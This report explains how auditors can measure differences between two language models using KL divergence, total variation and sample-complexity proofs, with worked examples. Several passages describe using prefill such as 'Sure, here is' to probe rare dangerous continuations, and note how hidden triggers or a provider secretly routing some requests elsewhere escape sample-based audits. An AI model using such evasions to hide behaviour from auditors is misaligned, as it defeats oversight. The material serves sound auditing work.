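# How well finite samples can measure the difference between two language models

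## Models as probability distributions, and what an auditor can observe

A language model takes a piece of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or word fragment from a fixed vocabulary) that could come next. To produce an answer, software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until it draws a special end marker. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers. Companies that host these models often change them by fine-tuning them (training them further on new examples), storing their weights at lower numerical precision to save money, or moving them to other hardware. Anyone who relies on a model, or who once checked it for safety, may want to know how much the new version differs from the old one. That person, the auditor, compares a reference model Q, usually the version before the change, with an updated model P, and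 often has only a limited number of outputs from each.

### From next tokens to whole texts

*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) defines a language model as a probability distribution over all finite strings of tokens. The probability of a string is the product of its next-token probabilities, including that of the end marker. If "No" has probability 0.6 as the first token and the end marker follows it with probability 0.5, the complete answer "No" has probability 0.3. Given a prompt x, the model defines a conditional distribution P(y | x) over answers y.

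There are infinitely many strings, and limiting their length still leaves a huge number. Meta's open-weight Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so there are about 10^1277 possible answers of 250 tokens. Most are gibberish with almost no probability, but no sample comes close to covering the rest, and two long answers to the same prompt will seldom match word for word.

### What the auditor has to fix first

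The difference between two models is undefined until the auditor chooses a prompt distribution (a collection of prompts and their frequencies), the settings for sampling tokens, and a measure of difference.

The average difference between two models depends on the prompts, because a change to a model may affect its answers to only some of them. Suppose fine-tuning has altered a model's answers to medical questions and nothing else. If 5% of the prompts are medical questions, the average difference is a twentieth of what it would be if all of them were.

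The main sampling setting is the temperature T, which raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 1, the software samples from the model's own probabilities. In the limit as T approaches zero, it always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. If one model starts an answer with "Yes" with probability 0.51 and another with probability 0.49, and both otherwise start with "No", they are almost the same at temperature 1, but under greedy decoding the first always starts with "Yes" and the second with "No". If the probabilities are instead 0.6 and 0.9, the models differ considerably at temperature 1, but both always start with "Yes" under greedy decoding. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) therefore object, in *Model Equality Testing*, to audits that use greedy decoding, since these check only the most likely next tokens,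 while users often sample.

Two copies of a model with identical weights can have different output distributions if they run on different serving software. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (Price, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares the same small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on two popular serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, using total variation distance, which runs from 0 (same distribution) to 1 (no overlap). For 500-token answers to a request for a story, with sampling restricted to the 20 likeliest tokens, the distance was 0.586. For a coding prompt it was 0.37. Sampling the story from the top 100 tokens instead of the top 5 reduced the distance from 0.86 to 0.45. A reported distance is therefore nearly meaningless without the prompt, answer length and sampling settings.

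### KL divergence and total variation distance

Suppose an auditor sends the same risky request many times to a reference model Q and an updated model P, and records only whether the model complies or refuses. Q complies 10% of the time, and P complies 50% of the time.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P‖Q), is the average over outputs of P of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, P's probability for the output divided by Q's:

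KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) ln [P(y) / Q(y)]

In the example, KL(P‖Q) is 0.5 ln 5 + 0.5 ln (0.5/0.9), or 0.511 nats (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). Each output of P adds on average 0.511 nats of evidence that the source is P rather than Q, so ten independent outputs typically move the odds from even to about 165 to 1 in favour of P. The other direction, KL(Q‖P), averages over outputs of Q and is 0.368 nats. The divergence is zero only when the distributions are equal, and it has no upper limit.

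Total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities the two models give to the same event. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences |P(y) − Q(y)|, which is 0.4 in the example. Price and colleagues point out that if a fair coin decides which model writes an output, the best possible guess at which model wrote it is wrong with probability (1 − TV)/2, which is 30% here.

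The table adds three more pairs of models. Its last column gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence, explained further down.

| P complies | Q complies | KL(P‖Q) | KL(Q‖P) | TV | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.511 | 0.368 | 0.4 | 0.102 |
| 0.1% | one in a billion | 0.0128 | 0.0010 | 0.001 | 0.0003 |
| 0.1% | never | infinite | 0.0010 | 0.001 | 0.0003 |
| always | never | infinite | infinite | 1 | 0.693 |

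In the middle rows, KL(P‖Q) rises from about 0.01 nats to infinity when a probability under Q drops from one in a billion to zero, a change that no sample of practical size from Q could detect. The next section covers how this affects certified bounds. Infinite values also occur in practice. A model's raw next-token probabilities are normally all above zero, but a provider that samples only from the top 20 tokens, or filters out swear words, sets some of them to zero. In the comparison of vLLM and SGLang, about half of the measured TV came from texts containing a token to which one of the two programs gave zero probability, and the estimated KL on those texts is infinite.

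Why do people use KL at all, then? Largely because it adds up over tokens. By the chain rule, the KL between two distributions over whole texts is the sum, over positions, of the average KL between the next-token distributions:

KL(P‖Q) = Σₜ E[ KL(P(next token | text so far) ‖ Q(next token | text so far)) ]

The average is over prefixes sampled from P. An auditor who compares next-token probabilities along texts from Q, or along a fixed corpus, computes a different quantity. Per-token gaps also add up over a text, so a gap of 0.002 nats per token becomes 1 nat after 500 tokens. Anyone reporting a KL should therefore state whether it is per token or per text. For a distribution of prompts, the auditor averages the per-prompt values, whether they are KL or TV.

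TV has no such rule for adding up tokens. What it offers instead is a guarantee about consequences. Let f be any score between 0 and 1 that depends on the prompt and the output, such as whether the answer is correct or how harmful a judge finds it. The change in its average is

E_P[f] − E_Q[f] = Σ (P(y) − Q(y)) f(y)

This sum is largest when f is 1 wherever P exceeds Q and 0 elsewhere, and then it equals TV. Exchanging P and Q gives the same limit in the other direction. So if TV is 0.01, no benchmark accuracy or rate of harmful answers on that prompt distribution can differ by more than one percentage point between the two models, including rates that nobody has thought to measure. This limit applies to scores of a single output. For a score that depends on n independent outputs, the limit is n times TV, which matters when one bad answer in a thousand is enough to do damage. Equal accuracy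 does not imply a small TV, because two equally accurate models can write very different texts.

### Inequalities that link the measures

Pinsker's inequality states that KL(P‖Q) ≥ 2·TV². In the example, KL is 0.511, which is more than 2 × 0.16 = 0.32. Equivalently, TV ≤ √(KL/2), so a KL of 0.02 nats guarantees a TV of at most 0.1 and the corresponding cap on every score. When KL is 2 or more, this bound is uninformative because TV never exceeds 1. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)), still gives a bound of 0.93 at KL = 2. TV gives no upper bound on KL in general, since KL can be infinite even when TV is tiny, as the table's third row shows.

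By the data-processing inequality, an auditor cannot increase KL or TV by applying the same procedure to both models' outputs, such as cutting them to their first 50 tokens, counting their words or labeling them as refusals. The difference between the labels is therefore a lower bound on the difference between the full texts. If compliance rates of 50% and 10% are known exactly, the full answers differ by a KL of at least 0.511 nats and a TV of at least 0.4. Matching refusal rates do not show that the texts are similar. If both models refuse 90% of the time, but one writes only in English and the other only in French, the TV is 0 for the labels and 1 for the texts.

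### Mutual information and its ceiling

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is the KL divergence between the two variables' joint distribution and the product of their separate distributions, and it is zero when the variables are independent.

If a fair coin chooses which of the two models answers the risky request, the probability is 0.25 that P answers and complies, 0.25 that P answers and refuses, 0.05 that Q answers and complies, and 0.45 that Q answers and refuses. If the model's identity and the answer were independent, with the same overall rates, these probabilities would be 0.15, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.35. The KL divergence of the first distribution from the second is the mutual information between the model's identity and the answer, which is 0.102 nats.

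This quantity is called the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It equals the average of KL(P‖M) and KL(Q‖M), where M is the even mixture of P and Q. It is always finite because M gives positive probability to everything that either model can produce. It also cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.693 nats, however long the text is, because that is all the information in the coin toss. An auditor who finds that outputs carry 0.69 nats about their origin can conclude that the two models are almost perfectly distinguishable, but cannot tell from this value whether KL(P‖Q) is 5, 500 or infinite.

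### What the auditor can see

Which of these quantities an auditor can compute depends on access. With the weakest access, the auditor can only send prompts and read finished answers, and the provider may control the sampling settings. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), requests to Claude Haiku 5.5, launched in October 2026, can fail if they set the temperature or restrict the tokens eligible for sampling. Anthropic documents the same error on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for any value other than the default. Auditors can therefore compare these models only at the provider's settings. By default, Haiku 5.5 also reasons before it answers and omits the text of that reasoning from the response, so the visible answer is a processed version of the full output. By the data-processing inequality, comparing only the visible parts can understate the difference between the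 full outputs but never overstate it.

In a prefix query, the auditor supplies the beginning of an answer and asks for the next token. This lets the auditor examine continuations that ordinary sampling rarely reaches. If a model opens its answer to a dangerous request with "Sure, here is" once in ten thousand runs, the auditor can supply those words and immediately see what follows. Commercial services call this prefill. Anthropic says that when the last message in a request belongs to the assistant, the response continues from it. Some models reject prefill requests, and Haiku 5.5 can reject them too.

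Other services return probabilities along with the text, often for only the k most likely next tokens. If the service samples only from those k tokens, the list includes every possible next token. If it samples from the whole vocabulary, the auditor can calculate the total probability of the unlisted tokens but not the probability of each one, and rare behaviour may well involve those tokens.

Full next-token probabilities remove that gap. The auditor multiplies them along a text to get P(y), does the same for Q, and divides to get the likelihood ratio for that text. In practice the probabilities are slightly noisy, because a server processes requests in groups and the grouping affects the arithmetic. Price and colleagues found that repeated queries varied by about 0.03% to 2%, depending on the program and the group size. A worse problem is that the reported probabilities may not be the ones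 the service samples from, in which case they aren't useful. Price and colleagues found that SGLang's built-in function for scoring a finished text gave probability zero to 37% of the texts SGLang had just generated.

An auditor with the weights can run the model at any setting and inspect its internal activations. Amini and colleagues explain that even this auditor can't compute an exact KL, because the definition sums over every possible string. The auditor has to estimate it by sampling texts and averaging. This report describes the estimators later, with the measurements that use them.

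An auditor typically has the published weights for Q but only text from P, the model a company hosts and claims is Q. The auditor can compute the probability Q assigns to each of P's answers, but not the probability P assigns to them, so the likelihood ratio stays unknown.

### Four tasks that are easy to confuse

An equality test uses samples from both models to check whether P and Q are exactly the same on the chosen prompts. Gao and colleagues formulate it as a choice between two hypotheses, P = Q and P ≠ Q. The false-positive rate is the probability of reporting a difference when none exists, and the auditor sets it in advance, commonly at 5%. Power is the probability of detecting a difference that does exist.

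Power is always defined for a particular difference. Suppose the auditor knows that Q complies with the risky request 10% of the time, draws 20 answers from P, and raises an alarm if five or more comply. The false-positive rate is 4.3%. The power is 99.4% if P complies half the time, but 17% if P complies 15% of the time. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that the models are equal unless the auditor also states which differences the test would have detected.

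With a large enough sample, however, an equality test will detect a difference between many pairs of models that everyone would call the same. Different software alone makes identical weights produce measurably different text. Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021) note in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* that statisticians have long criticised hypotheses of exact equality for this kind of reason.

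As a remedy, they study tolerant tests. A tolerant test must separate pairs at distance at most ε₁ from pairs at distance at least ε₂, with a stated probability of being right, and may give either answer for pairs in between. Their distances are twice the TV, while *Testing probability distributions underlying aggregated data* (Canonne and Rubinfeld, 2014) uses TV itself. A tolerant test is the right test for an auditor who accepts a TV of 0.02 and wants to catch anything above 0.1.

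An estimator of distance outputs a number, which Price and colleagues require to be within ε of the true TV with probability at least 1 − δ. If ε is small enough, the auditor can also use such an estimator as a tolerant test by comparing its output with a threshold. Many estimators in use lack this guarantee. They are right on average, but how far off a single estimate may be depends on features of P and Q that the auditor does not know.

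To certify an upper bound, the auditor computes a number B from the data and states that the true divergence is at most B, with a probability of error that holds for any P and Q. For TV, an estimate with a guaranteed error ε gives such a bound when ε is added to it. The auditor can also certify a lower bound on KL by applying the data-processing inequality to reliable counts of refusals. An upper bound on KL is much harder to certify because it has to account for outputs that never appeared in the sample.

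## Proofs about what samples can certify

A few hundred replies labeled as refusals or non-refusals are often enough to certify a small lower bound on KL, but large lower bounds can be impossible to certify. McAllester and Stratos proved in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2020, first circulated in 2018) that if an auditor knows Q only through N samples, no method can reliably certify that KL(P‖Q) is larger than ln N, even if the auditor knows P perfectly.

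### Events that no sample shows

The proof rests on a lemma about rare events. If a behavior occurs in at most one output in N, the probability that N independent outputs contain no instance of it is at least (1 − 1/N)^N, which is 1/4 for N = 2 and rises towards 1/e, about 37%, as N grows. An auditor who draws 10,000 answers therefore has more than a one-in-three chance of missing a behavior that occurs, on average, once in 10,000 answers.

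Such events do great damage to one popular way of estimating KL. By the Donsker–Varadhan formula, any function f that assigns a bounded score to each output gives a lower bound:

KL(P‖Q) ≥ E_P[f] − ln E_Q[e^f]

The best choice of f is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which a neural network can learn to approximate using samples from both models. But the exponential makes the estimate sensitive to rare outputs of Q. Suppose that f ranges from 0 to 50, and that in samples of 10,000 outputs from each model, every output of P scores 50 and every output of Q scores 0. The estimate is then 50 nats. However, one in 10,000 of Q's outputs might also score 50, and the sample might have missed them. In that case, E_Q[e^f] is at least e^50/10,000, and the formula gives at most ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats. A cautious auditor has to allow for this possibility, and so can certify at most 9.2 nats.

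Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues had published a theorem in *MINE* (2018) that seems to contradict this. Their method trains a neural network to maximize the Donsker–Varadhan expression. According to the theorem, the number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows only polynomially with M, the largest absolute score that the network can give. McAllester and Stratos found an error in the proof. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true average when the values lie in a known range. The proof applies the inequality correctly to the scores, which lie between −M and M, but then uses the same range for their exponentials, which can be as large as e^M (about 22,000 for M = 10). With the right range, the number of samples in the theorem grows exponentially with M. A large KL requires a large M, because the expression can never exceed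 2M. The August 2021 revision of *MINE* still contains the faulty step. *Neural Estimation of Statistical Divergences* (2021) has since supplied error bounds for this family of estimators, under additional conditions on the distributions.

### The mixture proof

One might hope that a different formula, without an exponential, would do better. McAllester and Stratos rule this out. Let B be any rule that takes a full description of P and N samples from Q and returns a number. Suppose that for every pair of distributions this number is at most KL(P‖Q) with probability at least 1 − δ. Now construct a decoy by mixing a little of P into Q:

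Q̃ = (1 − 1/N) Q + (1/N) P

The decoy Q̃ gives every output at least 1/N of the probability that P gives it, so the likelihood ratio P/Q̃ never exceeds N and KL(P‖Q̃) is at most ln N. The rule's guarantee holds for every distribution, including Q̃, so on samples from Q̃ the rule returns more than ln N with probability at most δ.

Each sample from Q̃ is drawn independently, from P with probability 1/N and from Q otherwise. By the lemma, all N samples come from Q with probability at least 1/4, and in that case the auditor holds N ordinary samples from Q. If the rule returned more than ln N on samples from Q with probability above 4δ, it would do so on samples from Q̃ with probability above δ, which would break the guarantee. So on samples from Q the rule returns at most ln N with probability at least 1 − 4δ, however large the true divergence is. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation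 Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) restates the result for an auditor who has only samples from both distributions.

The decoy could arise in practice. A hosting company that sends one request in 10,000 to P and the rest to Q produces exactly this mixture.

At 99% confidence (δ = 0.01), the theorem guarantees that the rule returns at most ln N at least 96% of the time. At the more usual 95% confidence, it guarantees this only 80% of the time. A decoy with weight 0.1/N on P gives a slightly higher limit that holds more often. Its divergence is at most ln N + 2.3, and all the coins land tails at least 90% of the time. A rule with 95% confidence therefore returns at most ln N + 2.3 at least 94% of the time.

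The auditor can also get close to the ceiling. Suppose P opens every reply with a certain notice and none of 10,000 replies from Q does. If the auditor chose the notice before sampling Q, then at 95% confidence Q uses it in fewer than 3 replies in 10,000. This certifies a KL of at least about 8.1 nats, compared with a ceiling of 9.2.

### How soon the limit matters

The difference between two models over a whole reply can easily exceed 9.2 nats, the most that 10,000 samples can certify. If the models differ by an average of 0.05 nats per token, their 200-token replies differ by 10 nats. At 500 tokens the difference is 25 nats, and the auditor would need at least e^25, or about 72 billion, samples to certify it. Ten times as many samples raise the ceiling by only 2.3 nats.

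Measured differences between real models are often far larger. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) compared 66 fine-tuned models with the models they came from, using the probabilities that each gave to 10,000 texts averaging 972 bytes. The median KL was 0.40 bits per byte, or about 270 nats per text. Certifying a KL that large would take at least 10^117 samples from Q. Even checkpoints saved 1,000 steps apart late in the training of one model family differed by 0.01 to 0.05 bits per byte, or roughly 7 to 34 nats per text. The paper used a fixed collection of texts instead of outputs of P, so these values only approximate KL(P‖Q), but no plausible correction would reduce 270 nats to 9.

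Spreading a total of N samples over many prompts does not help, because the same decoy can be built separately for each prompt. The average difference that the samples can certify across prompts is still limited by ln N.

Prefix queries let an auditor certify larger differences. The auditor feeds the reference model the beginnings of replies written by P and samples its next token after each one. The auditor can then certify a lower bound on the average divergence per token and multiply it by the length of the reply. The ln N ceiling now applies to each token instead of the whole reply, and typical differences per token are far below it.

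### The limit for mutual information

Mutual information is a KL divergence, so the mixture proof applies to it, but only in a setting that McAllester and Stratos call awkward, where the auditor knows the joint distribution exactly but has only samples of each variable on its own. Their main theorem covers the more natural case, where the auditor has N independent pairs, such as prompts and replies, and knows nothing else. Suppose a rule's lower bound on mutual information is correct with probability at least 99% for every distribution. Then for any distribution and any N of at least 50, the rule returns at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with probability at least 96%. For 10,000 pairs, this limit is 23.4 nats.

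The proof uses entropy, the average of −ln P(y), which measures how unpredictable a variable is. For discrete variables, mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either one, so a certified lower bound on mutual information is also a certified lower bound on entropy. McAllester and Stratos show that samples cannot certify a high entropy. They start from a distribution over a very large number of texts, keep the kN² most likely ones, and spread the remaining probability evenly over another kN². The altered distribution has at most 2kN² possible texts, so its entropy is at most ln(2kN²). The rules in this part of the proof may use only how often texts repeat, so they can detect the change only through repeats. But each text outside the top kN² is so rare that N samples will rarely contain the same one twice. This is the birthday problem, and it is why the limit depends on N². With k =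 34, for instance, the limit is 2 ln N + 4.2, just below the figure in the theorem.

McAllester and Stratos also give an intuitive reason to doubt that samples can certify a lower bound on the entropy of text. Such a bound would prove that no predictor, not even a superintelligent one, could ever do better than a certain level, and it would be strange if samples could prove that.

For comparing two models, the mutual-information theorem matters less than the KL theorem, because the Jensen–Shannon divergence stays below either ceiling anyway.

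### Why the direction matters

The ceiling on KL(P‖Q) depends on Q being available only through samples. An auditor with Q's published weights can escape it.

Suppose that P opens 90% of its replies with the same 50-token notice, and that Q gives each of those tokens a probability of about 0.135. The auditor multiplies these and finds that Q would open a reply this way with probability e^−100. Nobody could learn that by sampling from Q, since it would take around 10^43 replies to see the notice once. By the data-processing inequality, the labels "notice" and "no notice" alone give a lower bound:

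KL(P‖Q) ≥ 0.9 ln(0.9/e^−100) + 0.1 ln(0.1/(1 − e^−100)) ≈ 89.7 nats

If the 90% is an estimate from 900 of 1,000 replies, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that the true rate is above 86.1%, and the certified bound is still 85.7 nats. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) applies the same inequality to models trained on mathematics problems, where the event is a correct solution.

The auditor doesn't need a single telltale phrase. Let g be any normalized model, meaning one whose probabilities sum to one over all texts. McAllester and Stratos derive the Donsker–Varadhan formula from the identity

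KL(P‖Q) = E_P[ln g − ln Q] + KL(P‖g)

The last term is never negative, so E_P[ln g − ln Q] is a lower bound on KL(P‖Q), and the bound is tighter when g imitates P better. To get g, the auditor could fine-tune a copy of Q on half of the replies from P, then estimate the bound by averaging ln g − ln Q over the other half. The bound is the Donsker–Varadhan formula with f = ln(g/Q). With this f, the troublesome average E_Q[e^f] is the sum of g over all texts, which is exactly 1, so the auditor doesn't need samples from Q to estimate it.

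A few unseen replies might have hugely negative values of ln g − ln Q, which the auditor has to limit before turning that average into a certified bound. Replacing g with a mixture of 99% g and 1% Q keeps every value above −4.6 and lowers the average by at most 0.01 nats. The auditor can also cap the values at 100, which can only lower the average, so the bound remains valid. With 10,000 held-out replies, Hoeffding's inequality then gives a 95% confidence bound 1.3 nats below the average. If the average is 60 nats, the auditor can certify a lower bound of 58.7.

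The corresponding tool for mutual information is the Barber–Agakov bound, which requires the probabilities of only one of the two variables. *Improving Mutual Information Estimation with Annealed and Energy-Based Bounds* (Brekelmans, Huang et al., 2023) assumes these probabilities are known because working without them takes exponentially many samples. It also shows that extra samples from g do little to make up for a poor g. A standard extension compares each real sample with K − 1 draws from g, which improves the lower bound by at most ln K.

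The table gives the largest lower bound that the theorem allows in each direction, for whole replies and without further assumptions.

| Probabilities the auditor can compute | Limit on certified KL(P‖Q) | Limit on certified KL(Q‖P) |
|---|---|---|
| neither model's | about ln N | about ln N |
| Q's only | none | about ln N |
| P's only | about ln N | none |
| both models' | none | none |

When fine-tuning adds a behavior, such as the notice above, KL(P‖Q) becomes large, and an auditor with Q's weights can certify its full value. Removing a behavior makes KL(Q‖P) large. If Q always added a safety warning and P never does, the auditor can certify at most about ln N nats of KL(Q‖P), because the samples can't distinguish "never" from "once in a million replies".

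### Why samples give no upper bound on KL

An auditor would most like an upper bound on the divergence, since it would show that an update changed little, but knowing Q does not help to get one. Suppose that P gives a certain reply with probability 0.001. The auditor will miss it in 500 draws with probability 0.999^500, or about 61%. If Q gives the reply probability q, the reply contributes 0.001 × ln(0.001/q) to the divergence, which grows without limit as q shrinks. Realistic values of q can be small enough to matter. For example, a reply of 500 junk tokens, each with probability one in a billion under Q, would add about 10 nats.

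The mixture argument proves this. It uses a mixture that gives a reply Q almost never gives with probability 1/N, and otherwise samples from P. At least a quarter of the time, N samples from this mixture all come from P, yet the mixture's divergence from Q can be arbitrarily large. Any certified upper bound must also hold for the mixture, so no finite bound can be certified.

Like certificates, estimates of KL fail, at least in the worst case. Bu, Zou and colleagues (2016), in *Estimation of KL Divergence*, proved that every estimator based on samples from both distributions has infinite worst-case mean squared error at every sample size, even with only two possible outcomes. To adapt their example, suppose that P complies with a request half the time, while Q complies either once in 200,000 requests or with probability e^−100,000. A thousand draws from Q will almost certainly show no compliance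 in either case, but the KL is 5.4 nats in the first and about 50,000 in the second. Han, Jiao and Weissman (2016), in *Minimax Rate-Optimal Estimation of Divergences between Discrete Distributions*, independently proved the same result. They explained that it holds because the distribution of the auditor's samples changes smoothly with P and Q, while KL does not when probabilities approach zero.

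### What a classifier can certify about TV

Total variation distance (TV) behaves better, because an unseen event can add at most its own probability to it. A reply with probability 0.001 under P adds at most 0.001 to TV, whatever its probability under Q.

A classifier provides the simplest certified bound. Even the best guess at a text's origin is right only (1 + TV)/2 of the time, so if a classifier's true accuracy is a, TV is at least 2a − 1. *Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020) gives a short proof. Suppose an auditor trains a classifier on some replies and tests it on 1,000 others, half from each model, and it labels 70% correctly. By Hoeffding's inequality, its true accuracy is above 66.1% at 95% confidence, so TV is at least 0.32. By Pinsker's inequality, KL is then at least 0.21 nats in both directions. The auditor needs only independent samples,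 not probabilities from either model or assumptions about their text.

A classifier accuracy near 50% gives no upper bound on TV, because the models may be similar or the classifier may be poor. Accuracy is also insensitive to rare changes. If TV is 0.01, even the best possible classifier is right only 50.5% of the time, and shrinking the Hoeffding margin to half a percentage point takes about 60,000 held-out replies.

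*High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (Michel and Näf, 2020) shows that part of this problem comes from the usual decision rule, which assigns each sample to whichever source seems more likely. In the paper's simulation, the two distributions were identical except that 1% of the samples from one came from a different distribution. Michel and Näf trained a classifier on 10,000 samples from each source and tested it on another 10,000 from each. With the usual cutoff of 0.5, the test found no significant difference (p = 0.65). When they flagged only samples scoring above 0.7, they flagged 75 from the contaminated source and 13 from the other, and the p-value fell to 0.0009. Their proposed method searches over all cutoffs and corrects for the search, so the auditor does not have to guess the right one. In the same simulation, it certified a positive TV, while the bound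 based on the 0.5 cutoff was zero.

An auditor who can compute both models' probabilities can also get an upper bound on TV. TV equals the average, over replies y sampled from P, of 1 − Q(y)/P(y), with negative values set to zero. Each value lies between 0 and 1, so with 10,000 replies, the sample average plus 0.012 is an upper bound on TV at 95% confidence. From text alone, an upper bound takes far more samples than anyone could collect, for reasons the next section explains.

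### Which assumptions can restore estimation

These impossibility proofs all concern guarantees that hold for every distribution. Researchers who estimate mutual information in practice reply that nobody needs such a guarantee, because real data have structure and an estimator that exploits it can do well. *Approximating mutual information of high-dimensional variables using learned representations* (2024) argues for "strong, yet reasonable" assumptions, chiefly that a few hidden variables account for the dependence between two high-dimensional ones. Its method compresses both variables before estimating their mutual information, and it remained stable on simulated data with thousands of dimensions.

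Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, argue that the number of hidden variables, rather than the number of measured ones, determines how much data is needed to estimate mutual information. They report reliable estimates for 500-dimensional simulated data from as few as 256 samples. Their protocol repeats the estimate on smaller subsets of the data, checks whether the result drifts with sample size, and attaches a confidence interval or a warning. They accept that no estimator works for every distribution. In one of their tests, which passed both variables through random neural networks, every estimator they tried gave values that were too low, even with practically unlimited data.

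None of this contradicts McAllester and Stratos, who also propose an estimator without guarantees, the difference of entropies, covered in a later section. The disagreement is over what an auditor can reasonably assume, and here auditing differs from neuroscience or image analysis. A behavior that appears in one reply in 10,000 will be absent from most samples of a few thousand replies, and from all their subsets, so consistency checks will pass. Assuming a simple hidden structure may be reasonable when an auditor is tracking ordinary drift between versions of a model. But when the concern is a hidden trigger, or a provider that secretly sends a few requests to another model, the auditor would be assuming what the audit is supposed to find out.

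Language models may have a structure of their own. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) examines tables of a model's logits (its raw next-token scores), with a row for each beginning of a text and columns for possible continuations. It finds that these tables have approximately low rank, which means that a small number of patterns accounts for most of the entries. Low rank is a more specific assumption than hidden simplicity in general. The auditor can test it if the model's logits are available, but would have to assume it for a model that returns only text.

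A limit on the likelihood ratio is easier to defend, although not from text alone. Bu and colleagues and Han and colleagues both show that estimation becomes possible again if P/Q never exceeds a known value. The next section covers how many samples this requires. Sampling from only the top 20 tokens can break this condition. But an auditor who has both models' weights and samples from their full distributions can compute a limit on every token's likelihood ratio for most current designs, because a normalization step before the final layer limits the size of the logits.

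If this limit is 50 nats per token and replies stop at 200 tokens, the exact next-token KL summed along a reply is between 0 and 10,000 nats. The auditor samples 10,000 replies from P and averages these totals to estimate KL(P‖Q). Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 122 nats, which is useless if the true value is 10. The empirical Bernstein inequality also uses the variation between replies, and if the totals vary by only a few nats, the margin shrinks to about 9. The auditor could then certify that the divergence is at most about 19 nats.

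## Proofs about how many queries are needed

An auditor can estimate total variation distance (TV) from samples alone, but the number of samples needed grows with the number of possible outputs. This number is large but feasible for a single token, and far too large to be feasible for whole answers unless the auditor can make prefix queries.

Researchers measure the difficulty of such a task by its worst-case, or minimax, sample complexity. This is the smallest number of samples with which some method gives the right answer with a set probability, such as two-thirds, for every possible pair of distributions. To find it, researchers prove that a particular method succeeds with that many samples and that no method succeeds with far fewer. The proofs usually ignore constant factors, so the number of samples actually needed could be several times higher or lower than the counts below.

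### Comparing a single token

Suppose an auditor compares only the first token of two models' answers to one prompt, and sees no probabilities. With Llama 3's vocabulary there are k = 128,256 possible outcomes. Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, proved that telling P = Q apart from a distance of at least ε takes about

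max(k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3), k^(1/2)/ε²)

samples from each model. For ε = 0.1 this is about 55,000. Their distance is twice the TV, which changes only the constant.

Their test counts how often each token i appears, X_i times in the samples from P and Y_i times in those from Q, and adds up over all the tokens seen:

Z = Σ [(X_i − Y_i)² − X_i − Y_i] / (X_i + Y_i)

A token that appears only once adds nothing to Z, because (1 − 0)² − 1 = 0, so only repeated tokens affect the test. If P = Q, each appearance of a token is equally likely to come from either model, so the squared difference between its two counts equals its total count on average, and Z averages zero. If a token is more likely under one model, it tends to repeat within that model's samples, which raises Z.

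The formula comes from comparing how much a distance of ε raises Z with how much Z varies by chance. With N samples from each model and N below k, the increase is about N²ε²/k and the chance variation is about √N, so the increase is larger once N passes k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3). With N above k, the increase is about Nε² and the chance variation is about √k, so N must pass k^(1/2)/ε².

An auditor who tests hundreds of prompts needs an error probability far below one in three. Reaching one in a million by repeating the test and taking the majority verdict would take about 14 times as many samples. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Testing of Discrete Distributions with High Probability*, found a test that needs only about three times as many. They also studied the case where samples from one model are easier to get, as they are when the auditor runs the reference model locally.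 With at least k samples from Q, the auditor needs only about √k/ε² samples from P, or 36,000 here. An auditor who knew Q's probabilities exactly would need about the same number, so drawing still more samples from Q would not meaningfully reduce it.

Estimating TV takes far more samples than testing whether it is zero. The obvious method is to put each token's observed frequencies into the definition of TV, but this counts random differences between the samples as real ones. If both models chose uniformly among all 128,256 tokens, the true TV would be 0, but 10,000 samples from each would have few tokens in common, and the method would return about 0.93. With 4 million samples from each, it would still return about 0.1. *Minimax Estimation of the L₁ Distance* (Jiao, Han and Weissman, 2017) proved that this method needs about k/ε² samples in the worst case and that the best possible method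 needs about k/(ε² ln k). For k = 128,256 and ε = 0.1, these are 12.8 million and 1.1 million.

The obvious method works less well because |p − q| has a sharp corner where p = q. The better method uses the plain difference in frequencies for tokens whose counts clearly differ. For the other tokens, it replaces |p − q| with a polynomial that stays close to it, because a polynomial can be estimated without bias from samples and a function with a corner can't.

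### Why tolerance costs so much

Because a tolerant test has to accept small differences, it can need as many samples as estimating TV. To tell a TV below 0.05 from one above 0.1, the auditor again needs about k/(ε² ln k) samples, or 1.1 million, compared with 55,000 for the equality test.

This is because repeats reflect the squared differences between probabilities, while TV adds up their absolute values. Suppose Q chooses uniformly among 10,000 tokens. One updated model gives a single token an extra 1% of the probability, taken evenly from the rest, so its TV from Q is 0.01. A second doubles the probability of half the tokens and never uses the other half, so its TV is 0.5. The squared differences add up to almost exactly 0.0001 in both cases, so two samples from either updated model match with probability about 0.0002. This ambiguity doesn't matter for an equality test, which should reject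 both models, but it does for a tolerant test that should accept the first and reject the second.

In this example the auditor could still notice that one token keeps coming back. To prove their lower bound, Canonne and colleagues removed such clues by constructing distributions close to uniform and others far from uniform in which the numbers of tokens seen once, twice, three times and so on follow nearly the same pattern. Chan and colleagues found that tolerance raises the number of samples needed by at most a constant factor when the distance is based on squared differences, which fits this explanation.

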